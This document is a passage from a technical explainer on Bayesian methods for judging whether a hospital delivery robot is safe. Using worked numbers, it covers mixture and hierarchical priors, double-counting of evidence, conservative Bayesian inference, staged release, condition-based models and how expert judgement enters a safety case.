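Disagreement has the opposite effect. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that any discrepancy between the two data sets eventually drives the learned discount to zero. Every simulator differs from reality in some way, so with enough data on both sides such an analysis would discard the simulator completely, even if the difference were too small to matter. The robot's assessors have a more ordinary problem, because 400 crossings without a contact provide almost no information about the discount. Weights learned from paired trials avoid some of these problems because each pair is a separate comparison, but they also failed for contacts.

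### Testing whether the crossings contradict the prior

Before updating, the assessors should check whether the real results are plausible under the prior. Averaging over all the failure probabilities that a beta prior allows, the chance of $k$ contacts in $n$ crossings is

$$f(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which any statistical package can calculate.

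If the robot had made 4 contacts instead of none, the result would clearly conflict with the maker's prior, under which the probability of 4 or more contacts in 400 crossings is about 0.002. Under the panel's prior the probability is about 0.06, so the result would be surprising but not extraordinary. This is another way to show that the maker's prior fits poorly, but it works only if accidents occur.

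The beta update does not flag disagreement between the prior and the data. It combines the maker's prior with the 4 contacts to give Beta(4.5, 1396), which has a mean of 3.2 per 1,000. Neither source supports that rate, and the robot actually made contact at a rate of 10 per 1,000. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that a prior of this kind always produces a compromise with the data, however badly the two disagree.

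Passing the test gives only weak reassurance. At the usual 5% level, two or more contacts in 400 crossings would conflict with the maker's prior. But a robot with a true rate of 5 contacts per 1,000 crossings, five times the claimed limit, has a 41% chance of making fewer than two. The observed result of no contacts has a probability of 0.85 under the maker's prior and 0.62 under the panel's, so the assessors cannot use it to decide which prior to believe.

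### Mixing the expert prior with a vague one

A mixture prior prepares for conflict in advance. The assessors give the expert prior a weight $\omega$ and a vaguer prior the rest:

$$\pi(p) = \omega\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(p) + (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(p).$$

After the data, each part is updated separately, and the weight on the expert part becomes

$$\tilde\omega = \frac{\omega f_{\text{expert}}(k)}{\omega f_{\text{expert}}(k) + (1-\omega) f_{\text{vague}}(k)}.$$

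Once the data are in, the part of the prior that predicted the result better gains weight. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 paper on testing car electronics, where the weight is called a "knowledge factor", though most later uses of the method are in medicine. People usually set the prior weight $\omega$ by asking experts how likely the outside information is to be relevant. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for clinical trials, gives the vague part a weight of 20% in its example.

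Suppose the assessors mix the maker's prior equally with a uniform one and the robot makes 4 contacts. The weight on the maker's prior falls only from 0.50 to about 0.38, even though the result had a probability of 0.002 under that prior. The fall is small because the result was also improbable under the uniform prior. That prior spreads its probability evenly over all 401 possible counts, from 0 to 400, so exactly 4 contacts had a probability of 1 in 401.

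After 400 crossings with no contacts, the weight on the maker's prior rises from 0.50 to 0.997. Confidence in the claim is then 0.90, almost the same as without the mixture, so an assessor who initially gave the experts only half the weight has gained practically no protection.

Ratta and colleagues study the extreme form of this problem, known as Lindley's paradox. If the vague part is made wider and wider while $\omega$ stays fixed, the posterior weight on the informative part approaches 1, whatever the data. In their hypothetical drug trial, a weight of 0.5 with one vague prior and a weight of 0.11 with a much vaguer one gave practically the same results unless the conflict was large. Readers therefore need to know the vague prior to interpret a value of $\omega$.

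They propose asking experts which result would leave them 50% confident that the outside information is relevant, rather than asking for $\omega$ directly. The analyst then calculates the $\omega$ that produces this confidence. If the hospital's experts would reach that point at 2 contacts in 400 crossings, the maker's prior should get a weight of only 9% in a mixture with the uniform one. This question is easier to answer, but it solves little in this case, since the clean record would still raise confidence to 0.89.

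Choosing a more realistic alternative helps more. If the assessors replace the uniform prior with Beta(1, 100), which describes a poor robot averaging about 10 contacts per 1,000 crossings, 4 contacts cut the weight on the maker's prior from 0.50 to 0.02. After the clean record, that weight and confidence in the claim are both 0.81. The alternative should be a serious description of how the robot could be bad, and the ward nurse may be a better source for it than the statistician.

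*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a method that chooses $\omega$ from the data. It uses the smallest weight on the vague prior at which the result no longer counts as a conflict. For 4 contacts, with the one-sided test above and a uniform prior as the vague alternative, that weight is only about 5%. The updated mixture still puts 92% of its weight on the maker's prior, so most of the problem remains even though the test no longer flags a conflict.

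### Learning how far the sources differ

A hierarchical model replaces the discount with a measure of how much sources usually differ. Each source $j$, such as a simulator, another hospital or an earlier robot, has its own failure probability $p_j$. On a logarithmic scale of odds, these probabilities scatter around a common centre:

$$\theta_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}, \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

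The smaller $\tau$ is, the more the sources resemble one another and the more the estimate for the new robot draws on the others. Statisticians call the resulting prior for the new robot a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. It has heavier tails than a beta distribution, so strongly conflicting data largely override it. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes the common practice of mixing it with a weakly informative prior as a further precaution.

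With a single simulator, the assessors can model the difference between the real and simulated rates directly. For example, they might leave out the panel's estimate and treat the simulated rate of 0.5 per 1,000 as exact. If they then give the real rate a 95% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the simulated rate, in either direction, their confidence in the claim is 0.89 before the real crossings and 0.92 after them. With a factor of 10, their confidence is 0.72 before and 0.83 after. An engineer can defend or attack "within a factor of 3" more easily than "a discount of 25%", and the assessors can use a record of earlier simulators to check whether the factor is reasonable.

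That record has to contain several comparisons before the data can set $\tau$. Suppose the maker has simulated and real rates for five earlier robots, and they suggest a factor of 3. Even if every rate were exact, the true factor could plausibly be anything from 2 to 15. Most makers would have fewer than five comparisons for contacts, and the answer would then depend mainly on the prior for $\tau$, which again comes from people. They might have enough data on close passes, but then an expert must judge whether a simulator that gets close passes right also gets contacts right.

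### Counting the same crossings twice

The assessors kept the clean record out of the experts' briefing to avoid counting it twice, but experts who work with a robot tend to hear how its tests are going. Suppose the experts behind the maker's Beta(0.5, 1000) already knew about the 400 clean crossings and had taken full account of them. Without the crossings, their opinion would have been Beta(0.5, 600). Counting the crossings once gives Beta(0.5, 1000), so the right confidence is 0.84. Updating on the same crossings again would raise it to 0.91 without any new evidence.

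Nobody knows how far the results influenced an expert, so the assessors can calculate both extremes. For the panel's prior, confidence is 0.75 if the experts took no account of the crossings and 0.52 if their answers already included them. The detector engineer has only 0.03% of the panel's weight, but he knew the results and took part in the discussion before the others gave their final answers. If he mentioned the results there, they could still have affected the estimate through the porter's or the safety engineer's answers. Comparing the private first answers with the final ones may show whether this happened.

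Simulation results can also be counted twice. The maker's prior has a mean of 0.5 contacts per 1,000, exactly the simulated rate. That may be a coincidence, but a reviewer should ask whether the statistician took the mean from the simulator. If so, adding the simulated runs to that prior counts them twice. Real crossings can also be counted twice if engineers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced them, because the simulated results then reflect those crossings too.

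The most reliable way to prevent this is to collect the experts' answers before the tests and store them with a date. If the tests are already over and there is no time for new ones, the assessors can treat the experts' answer as the posterior and leave the old crossings out of the calculation. Their record of who knew which results should also cover each simulator setting and each discount. Werling and colleagues address a related problem by recommending that developers' access to the validation data be restricted, so that the data cannot influence the system, even indirectly, before they are used to judge it. A hospital could similarly restrict access to its test recordings until the panel has answered.

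### Published uses on robots and vehicles

Zhao and colleagues use an expert prior in an underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them if necessary. The prior describes how often a cleaning attempt fails, and the robot updates it after each attempt to decide whether to try again or move on. At the third chain, the first two attempts failed. After each failure, fewer plans for the rest of the mission met the limits on risk and energy, but enough remained for a third attempt, which succeeded. The mission was simulated, so it shows that the calculation can run during operation but not that the estimates are accurate.

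The prior in that system can be a range instead of a single distribution, because several experts may propose different values. In the hospital example, the assessors might accept any prior mean from 0.5 to 2 contacts per 1,000 crossings and any strength from 250 to 1,000 crossings. After 400 clean crossings, the posterior mean lies between about 0.2 and 1.4 per 1,000. If there are 4 contacts in those 400 crossings, it lies between 3.2 and 6.9, a range more than twice as wide as the prior one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) presents this widening as useful because it shows that the prior and the data conflict. A single beta prior or a fixed discount does not show this conflict in the result.

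*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) combines priors chosen by the user with Californian road-test records, mainly Waymo's, from December 2017 to November 2019. The records list disengagements, which occur when a car leaves automated mode. The paper uses the posterior to plan further tests, and its model allows the disengagement rate to change as the cars improve. Disengagements are frequent enough for the data to influence the posterior substantially, but someone must still judge what they imply about crashes.

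Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, shares data between vehicles of the same type. His method uses the whole fleet's miles to estimate a separate failure probability for each operating condition, then weights these probabilities by how often a given vehicle meets each condition. Suppose hospital robots make 0.2 contacts per 1,000 crossings at night and 2 per 1,000 during visiting hours. A hospital where a fifth of crossings fall in visiting hours can expect 0.56 contacts per 1,000, which is within the maker's claim. A hospital where three-fifths of crossings fall in visiting hours can expect 1.28, which exceeds the claim. Popov finds that sharing data reduces uncertainty much faster than relying on each vehicle's own record. His examples are invented, because the American, British and German accident databases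 he examined lacked the necessary detail.

Methods for combining simulated and real driving data are less developed. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example in which 2,000 simulated scenarios produce 45 near-misses, then 58 after the developers improve the simulator. It suggests basing initial trust in a simulator on the quality of its physical models and development, then raising or lowering that trust as simulated results are compared with real ones. It leaves the Bayesian model for this to future work, so a team that wants to give simulated miles less weight than real ones still has to justify the weight it chooses.

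## Drawing conservative conclusions from partial expert beliefs

A beta prior commits experts to many claims they were never asked about. For example, the maker's Beta(0.5, 1000) gives a 25% chance that the hospital robot makes contact on fewer than 1 crossing in 20,000. None of the experts said this or has the experience to defend it. It follows from the shape of the beta distribution, which the statistician chose because it makes the arithmetic easy. Zhao and colleagues point out that such added assumptions may do no harm when there are plenty of data, but can seriously affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures.

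Conservative Bayesian inference asks experts for only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the safety claim.

### The worst prior that fits one belief

Suppose the experts behind the maker's prior will defend only one part of it, that they are 68% sure the failure probability is at most 0.5 in 1,000. The claim being assessed is still that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Every prior that fits the experts' belief puts 68% of its probability at or below 0.5 in 1,000 and 32% above it. Among these priors, the assessor looks for the one under which 400 failure-free crossings support the claim least.

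1. The higher the failure probability, the less likely a clean record is. The 68% therefore helps the claim least if all of it sits at 0.5 in 1,000, the highest value that the belief allows.
2. None of the 32% should lie between 0.5 and 1 in 1,000, because it would then count in favour of the claim.
3. The 32% hurts the claim most if a robot that breaks the claim could easily have produced the clean record. All of it therefore sits just above 1 in 1,000.

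Zhao and colleagues prove that no other prior consistent with the belief gives a lower answer. If the experts have confidence $\theta$ in a target $\epsilon$, and the claim is $b$, the confidence in the claim after $n$ clean crossings is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For the hospital robot this gives

$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.9995^{400}}{0.68 \times 0.9995^{400} + 0.32 \times 0.999^{400}} \approx \frac{0.557}{0.557+0.214} \approx 0.72.$$

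The full prior, which contains the same belief, gave a confidence of 0.91. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior's curve. The 68% belief alone is also compatible with a confidence of almost 1, since the remaining 32% of the probability could all lie at failure rates so high that the clean record rules them out.

The robot would need about 4,380 clean crossings to reach a confidence of 0.95, compared with 920 under the full prior. The plain bound for a clean record requires fewer than 4,380, at 2,995, because the target of 0.5 in 1,000 is so close to the claim of 1 in 1,000. Robots with either rate produce long clean runs, so it takes many crossings to tell them apart. The hospital's own panel was less optimistic than the maker's experts. Its fitted prior gives only a 38% chance of a rate at or below 0.5 in 1,000, which leads to a confidence of 0.43 after 400 crossings.

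### Choosing which beliefs to ask for

Asking the experts only how sure they are of the claim itself is useless for this method. If they are 50% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts half its probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other half just above it. No amount of failure-free operation can distinguish between those two rates, so the confidence stays at 0.50.

The assessors should therefore ask the experts about a target much stricter than the claim. The experts also have to explain how their reason for the belief applies to the event they were asked about. For example, a bumper switch that cuts the motor is simple enough for engineers to verify, but it only acts after contact, so it would not support a claim about how often contact occurs.

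After the experts state one belief, adding more can help a great deal. Each row in this table adds to the beliefs in the row above, and all the beliefs come from the maker's prior.

| Beliefs the experts will defend | Confidence after 400 clean crossings | Clean crossings needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% sure of at most 0.5 in 1,000 | 0.72 | 4,380 |
| Also 84% sure of at most 1 in 1,000 | 0.86 | 2,885 |
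| Also 35% sure of at most 0.1, and 95% sure of at most 2 | 0.88 | 1,550 |
| The whole curve | 0.91 | 920 |

The belief about the claim itself is useless alone, but it makes the largest difference to the result after 400 crossings. Without it, the worst prior can put the whole 32% just above the claim, but with it the worst prior can put only 16% there. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one as the experts' statements become more detailed. The assessors can therefore stop at whatever level of detail the experts are willing to defend.

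### What a single contact does

After a failure, the worst prior is different. A robot with a failure probability of zero could never have made the contact, so if the prior could put all of the experts' 68% at zero, one contact would reduce confidence in the claim to zero. To prevent this, the experts also have to state the lowest failure probability they consider possible. In their road example, Zhao and colleagues use 1 fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

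Suppose the hospital's experts set the floor at 1 contact in a million crossings, and the robot makes 1 contact in its 400. The worst prior then puts the 68% at the floor, where a contact in 400 crossings would be very unlikely, and the 32% at 1 in 400, the rate that best fits the record. Confidence in the claim drops from 0.72 to about 0.002, whereas the maker's full prior would still give 0.58. To reach 0.95 with only that one contact, the robot would need about 9,100 crossings in total, compared with 2,900 under the full prior.

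The floor has a surprisingly large effect. Lowering it to 1 in a billion would add another 6,900 crossings, although nobody could tell from experience which of the two floors is right.

In the road example, the 90% prior confidence reduced RAND's mileage requirement only when there had been no deaths. If the fleet has had 43 deaths and its maker wants 95% confidence in a rate below 8.72 deaths per billion miles, the method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. With a single death and a claim of 4.12 per billion miles, it requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra miles serve public safety, because the other priors contain optimistic assumptions that nobody has defended.

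### When clean crossings come in runs

All these calculations assume that the result of one crossing does not affect the probability of the next. If the hospital tested the robot in a quiet week, each clean crossing made another more likely, and 400 of them are weaker evidence than 400 independent ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor quantify doubts about independence. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability $p$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if $\lambda = p$, while both failures and successes tend to cluster if $\lambda$ is higher. In the most extreme case, $\lambda = 1$, every result repeats the first, so a clean record of any length has a probability of $1-p$.

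They tried this on a nuclear protection system with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The hypothetical assessors thought there was a 5% chance that successes and failures clustered and another 5% chance that they tended to alternate. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence at first rose almost in step with the confidence from the usual calculation. It then peaked and fell towards zero, while the usual figure kept rising towards certainty. The possibility of clustering caused the whole decline, and the possibility of alternation made no visible difference.

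A later paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, gives a version that needs only a belief about a target, so it fits the hospital case. With the 68% belief and a 5% suspicion of clustering, the lowest possible confidence is very nearly

$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.9995^n}{0.68 \times 0.9995^n + 0.27 \times 0.999^n + 0.05 \times 0.999}.$$

The last term does not shrink as $n$ grows. It represents a robot that does not meet the claim but happened to be in a failure-free run when the tests began.

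| Clean crossings | Confidence if crossings are independent | With a 5% suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 1,700 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4,380 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

After 400 crossings, the suspicion hardly matters. After 4,380, the robot fails because of it and would otherwise pass, and it will keep failing however long it runs. The confidence could reach 0.95 only if the suspicion were no more than about 1 in 1,000.

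The worry behind the worst case is sensible, even though the literal case, a robot that would hit somebody either on every crossing or on none, is absurd. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary reasons why a poor system might have a long clean record: the tests were too easy, or whoever checked the results missed the failures. The hospital can investigate both by comparing the test conditions with normal use and by staging contacts to see whether the judges notice them. After enough clean crossings, the hospital learns more from these checks than from further crossings.

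Salako and Zhao also report that, under the model, a record with a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than a spotless one, because a failure followed by a success shows that results do not simply repeat. This is better read as a warning that a very long clean record needs an explanation than as a reason for a hospital to prefer a robot that has hit somebody.

If the experts have some confidence that the system cannot fail at all, the worst-case confidence levels off instead of continuing to fall. For the hospital robot, 68% confidence in perfection and a 5% suspicion of clustering would give a limit of about 0.93. Confidence in perfection may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not think it is for a vehicle that relies on machine learning.

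### Releasing a robot in stages

Many hospitals could not wait for 4,380 supervised crossings. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a different approach for automated vehicles. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the maker releases vehicles in stages. At each stage, conservative inference gives a lower limit on the chance that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. This limits early risk, and the predictions gradually improve with safe operation. Popov also finds gradual release appealing, because nobody can foresee all the conditions that highly automated vehicles will meet.

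The worst prior is different here because the question is about the next 100 crossings, not the long-run failure rate. A robot that fails on every crossing could not have survived the first 400, and one with a failure rate just above the claimed rate would probably survive the next 100 too. The most damaging failure rate is between these two, and Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows how to find it. For the hospital robot after 400 crossings without a failure, it is about 3 in 1,000.

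Suppose the hospital will allow a batch only if the worst-case chance of completing it without contact is at least 90%. With the 68% belief and no crossings, no batch qualifies, because the experts leave a 32% chance that the robot is arbitrarily bad. After 400 clean crossings, the hospital could allow a batch of about 128 more. After 1,000 it could allow 165, and after 2,000 about 185.

These batches grow slowly and would never exceed about 210 crossings, because the experts have not said that the robot's rate might be better than 0.5 in 1,000. If they could defend 68% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the hospital could allow another 400 crossings after the first 400, and about 1,660 more after the first 2,000. Staged release therefore works well only if there is a real chance that the robot is far better than the claim. None of the five experts on the hospital's panel gave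 even a 5% chance to a rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower.

A staged plan also needs a rule for what happens after a contact. One contact would remove nearly all of the conservative confidence, so the hospital should expect to stop the programme and investigate, and it should tell the maker this before the first batch.

### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that the worst-case method does not compensate for poor records. The monitor in their example can intervene unnecessarily or miss a necessary intervention, but some logs record only that a mistake occurred, not which kind.

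The hospital robot could have a similar monitor, which decides at every crossing whether to stop the robot. Suppose the experts are 68% sure that the monitor makes at most 0.5 mistakes of either kind per 1,000 decisions, the claim is that it makes at most 1 per 1,000, and the log contains one mistake. If the log doesn't record which kind of mistake it was, only the total rate matters. With a floor of 1 in a million on that rate, the numbers are the same as for the single contact above, and the assessors reach 0.95 confidence in the claim after about 9,100 decisions.

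Now suppose the log shows that the mistake was a missed stop. The experts' belief about the total allows for a "good" monitor that makes unnecessary stops but practically never misses a necessary one. The worst prior puts the whole 68% on this kind of monitor, which should not have missed a stop, so confidence falls to zero and no later record can restore it.

The experts can rule this out by stating a floor for each type of mistake. If both floors are 0.5 in a million, confidence returns to 0.95 after about 19,600 decisions, more than twice as many as with the log that omits the type. The same would be true if the mistake had been an unnecessary stop. The mistake must have been one of these two types, so the analysis without the type is too optimistic.

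In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of mistake needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence. An assessor who takes the type into account, with a floor for each type, needs about 10 trillion.

If the log contains no failures, all the versions give the same answer, so a missing type doesn't affect the result. If there are failures of unknown type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst case for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two missed stops, two unnecessary stops, or one of each.

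### Popov's case against a single failure probability

A simple record also omits road and weather conditions. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues that a single failure probability per mile is the wrong quantity to estimate, because risk depends on the conditions and the mix of conditions changes. An analysis that treats all miles alike does not account for a fleet moving into harder conditions.

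His alternative is the model that he also uses to share data across a fleet. If condition $i$ has failure probability $\theta_i$ and makes up a share $\psi_i$ of the driving, the overall rate is

$$\Theta = \sum_i \psi_i\,\theta_i.$$

The assessor starts with a beta prior for each condition's failure probability $\theta_i$ and a Dirichlet prior for the conditions' shares. A Dirichlet distribution is a joint distribution for proportions that add up to one. Miles driven in a condition update the assessor's beliefs about both its failure probability and its share.

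Popov's invented example has five conditions and 500 accident-free miles. The table shows the means calculated from his priors, before and after those miles.

| Condition | Share before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
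| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | | | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The estimated failure probability falls in every condition, but the overall failure rate rises because the vehicles spent far more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous. In a model with a single failure probability, the same 500 miles would count only as evidence of safety.

The example supports Popov's point, but it also depends on why the cars drove those miles. If they were carrying passengers, the vehicles face a harder mix of conditions than the assessor expected. If the maker deliberately sent them into difficult conditions, those miles are no evidence of future use, so the shares should stay as they were and the overall rate would fall to 1.95. Anyone who uses this model therefore has to keep planned test driving separate from ordinary use.

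If only 40 of the hospital's 400 clean crossings took place during visiting hours, the plain upper bound for those hours is about 72 contacts per 1,000 crossings, almost ten times the bound for the whole record. Popov's other 2025 paper suggests that a maker could also use this idea to send a safety warning only to the vehicles whose mix of conditions invalidates the claim, instead of recalling the whole fleet.

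In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) also compared his model with conservative inference. He reported that the supposedly conservative method was slightly more optimistic than his own after the 500 accident-free miles, but "massively conservative", to the point of being hardly useful, after two accidents in 500 miles.

Both results follow from the formulas. The settings in his paper suggest that he used the same rate as target and claim, in which case miles without accidents don't change the conservative answer. His own model's answer got worse because the conditions changed. After two accidents, the floor determines the conservative answer. Given his 41% prior confidence in a rate of at most 2 per 1,000 miles and his floor of 1 in 100,000, confidence falls to about 0.003%.

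Salako and Muhammad reply in their 2026 paper that conservative inference guarantees only the lowest answer for a given body of evidence and model, and that the analysis would have given a conservative answer if it had included the conditions. They are right about the mathematics, but they concede most of Popov's point, because an assessor who calls a result "conservative" without dividing up the conditions may be giving false reassurance.

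Popov's model requires a full prior for each of the five conditions and another for their shares, while the method he criticises exists because experts struggle to justify even one full prior. For the hospital, a reasonable compromise is to apply conservative inference separately to nights and visiting hours. But if the experts held their 68% belief about visiting hours alone, the 40 clean crossings from those hours would raise it only to 68.4%.

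### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

No expert believes that the robot's failure probability is either exactly 0.5 in 1,000 or just above 1 in 1,000. Critics can reasonably object to a hospital basing a decision on a prior that nobody holds. After a failure, the worst prior also depends on the test results, so nobody could have chosen it in advance.

In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad answer that the assessor's beliefs are the statements that the experts agreed to defend. The worst prior only shows what those statements fail to rule out, so it does not represent what the assessor believes. If the experts find that prior ridiculous, they can say why, and their objection is a further belief to add to the analysis. In the hospital example, an expert who objects that the robot could not possibly have a 32% chance of breaking the claim is stating the belief in the second row of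 the table.

This approach works well for clean records. After 1,000 clean crossings, the maker's full prior would give a confidence above 0.95, while the 68% belief alone would guarantee only 0.78. A reviewer would then know that the robot passes because of the shape of the prior, and could ask the experts about the parts of it that affect the result. When both figures fall on the same side of the hospital's requirement, as they do after 400 crossings, nobody needs to decide which one to use.

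The reply is weaker once the robot has failed, because the result then depends mostly on the floor. Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest supporting a floor with evidence from comparable systems, such as the errors that the best pedestrian detectors still make on standard tests. They also suggest lowering the floor, to zero if necessary, when the experts will not rule out smaller values. Evidence from comparable systems can show that perfection is unrealistic, but it can hardly distinguish a floor of 1 in a million from one of 1 in a billion. Popov's complaint that the method is brittle seems justified here. After a contact, the hospital would learn more from investigating the cause than from a worst-case confidence of 0.002.

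It is fair to object to the extra trials only if the experts could have said more. If they can defend the additional beliefs in the table, the requirement falls from 4,380 crossings to 1,550. Otherwise, using a full prior that requires only 920 would let the maker skip 3,460 crossings based on opinions that nobody holds.

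## Presenting expert judgement in a safety case

The same 400 clean crossings can support a confidence of 0.91 in the maker's claim or only 0.43, depending on whose beliefs the assessors use and how they use them. Whoever decides whether the robot may start work needs to see why these figures differ. That explanation usually goes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

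A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each of these to evidence. Part of the safety case for the hospital robot might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Measured evidence | What somebody must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely touches anybody in real corridors | 400 crossings without contact | Whether those crossings resembled normal use |
| The robot rarely touches anybody in simulation | 10 contacts in 20,000 runs | Whether the simulator reproduces the contacts that would really happen |
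| The tests covered the hazards that matter | Staged runs with drip stands and in dim light | Whether the list of hazards is complete |
| The hospital will use the robot that was tested | Software version logs | Whether the retraining after crossing 250 changed the robot's behaviour |

The measurements and records in the middle column support the main claim only if the judgements in the right column are sound. Gleirscher, Kugele and Linker (2018) write in *SCAV'18*, a workshop report on automated vehicles, that safety cases typically represent the judgements of expert committees. They add that uncertainty can enter through the reasoning as well as the evidence, so a review that checks only the measurements is incomplete.

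Completeness is the hardest of these judgements to check, because nobody can directly count the hazards that everyone missed. A method that ecologists use to count wild animals gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose the nurse and the safety engineer list hazards separately. She names 12, he names 10, and 4 are on both lists. If each hazard were equally easy to think of and the two people thought independently, there would be about 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 hazards in total. Together they have named 18, so about 12 would be missing. The estimate is too high if the two know about different things, and too low if they trained on the same accident reports. Even so, a small overlap is a good reason to ask a third person.

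### Reviewing the simulator

Whether a simulator is credible is too broad a question for a reviewer to answer. *Using simulation*, the University of York's guide to testing robots that work alongside people, breaks it into smaller questions, starting from the hazards in the safety analysis. In its example, an operator must not stand close to an active welding machine, so the simulator has to represent the distance between them and whether the machine is on. If the hazard is a collision with a drip stand, the hospital's simulator has to include drip stands and the patients attached to them. A reviewer would reject a simulator that lacks these before looking at its results.

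Next, the reviewer checks the rule for deciding when the simulated robot has done something dangerous. York's guide recommends a rule that flags too much over one that flags too little. For example, the rule might flag every operator within a metre of the active welder, including one standing safely behind a barrier. The reviewer then at least knows that the rule overcounts dangerous events.

Simulators can also miss accidents that happen between time steps. Many calculate positions at fixed intervals and fill in the movement between them. If the hospital's simulator checks for contact every half second, and a typical brush against somebody's leg lasts a fifth of a second, it will detect only about 40% of these contacts. The 10 recorded contacts would then represent about 25, or 1.25 per 1,000 crossings, which is above the maker's limit. Rerunning a sample of the crossings with a much shorter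 step would show whether this is happening.

Simulations can't cover every combination of corridor, lighting and crowd, so the safety case should state the range of conditions they did cover, and the hospital should watch for conditions outside that range. Some faults are too complicated to simulate accurately, such as York's example of an oily part slipping from a robot's grip. Testers can instead make the simulated robot drop the part at random moments and check that the robot never throws it at anyone. The hospital's testers could likewise make the person detector fail at random and check whether another sensor stops the robot.

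All these checks establish that the simulator can simulate the relevant accidents. Paired and staged trials, such as the collisions with a padded dummy described earlier, test whether it simulates them accurately. A reviewer should ask for both the checks and the trials.

### Turning opinions into a confidence figure

Several methods turn reviewers' judgements into numbers and propagate them through the argument to the main claim. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reviewer divide 100% of their belief among "true", "false" and "don't know". This distinguishes a reviewer who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen none, although both might give the claim a 50% probability.

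Suppose two members of the panel consider the statement that the simulator reproduces at least 85% of real contacts. The safety engineer gives 0.7 to true, 0.1 to false and 0.2 to "don't know". The pedestrian researcher gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Dempster's rule combines them as follows:

1. Multiply each of the engineer's three numbers by each of the researcher's.
2. Add the products in which at least one of them says "true" and neither says "false": 0.21 + 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.55. The same sum for "false" is 0.13, and the product for two "don't knows" is 0.08.
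3. Discard the products in which they contradict each other, which add up to 0.24, and divide the others by the remaining 0.76.

The result is 0.72 for true, 0.17 for false and 0.11 for "don't know".

Subjective logic builds on the same idea but treats an opinion as if it came from counting cases. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the conversion. With $r$ favourable cases, $s$ unfavourable ones and a constant $W$, usually 2 for a yes-or-no question, the belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$ are

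$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

The single confidence figure is $b + au$, where $b$ is the belief, $u$ is the uncertainty and the base rate $a$ is the probability one would give the statement without any evidence. The engineer's opinion is equivalent to 7 favourable cases and 1 unfavourable one, and the researcher's to 1.5 of each. If the engineer and the researcher relied on separate evidence, the analyst can add their cases. The totals of 8.5 favourable and 2.5 unfavourable cases give a belief of 0.65, a disbelief of 0.19 and an uncertainty of 0.15. With a base rate of one half, the confidence figure is 0.73.

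If the main claim requires three independent statements to be true, and each has a probability of 0.73, the probability that all three are true is 0.73³, or about 0.39.

### How CUBICS and Certus work

CUBICS applies subjective logic to one learned component at a time, such as a pedestrian detector. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate opinion for each. When the situation is uncertain, it splits the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when the detector missed a pedestrian, it counts 0.8 of a failure towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. To get an overall opinion, it then weights the situations by how often they occur.

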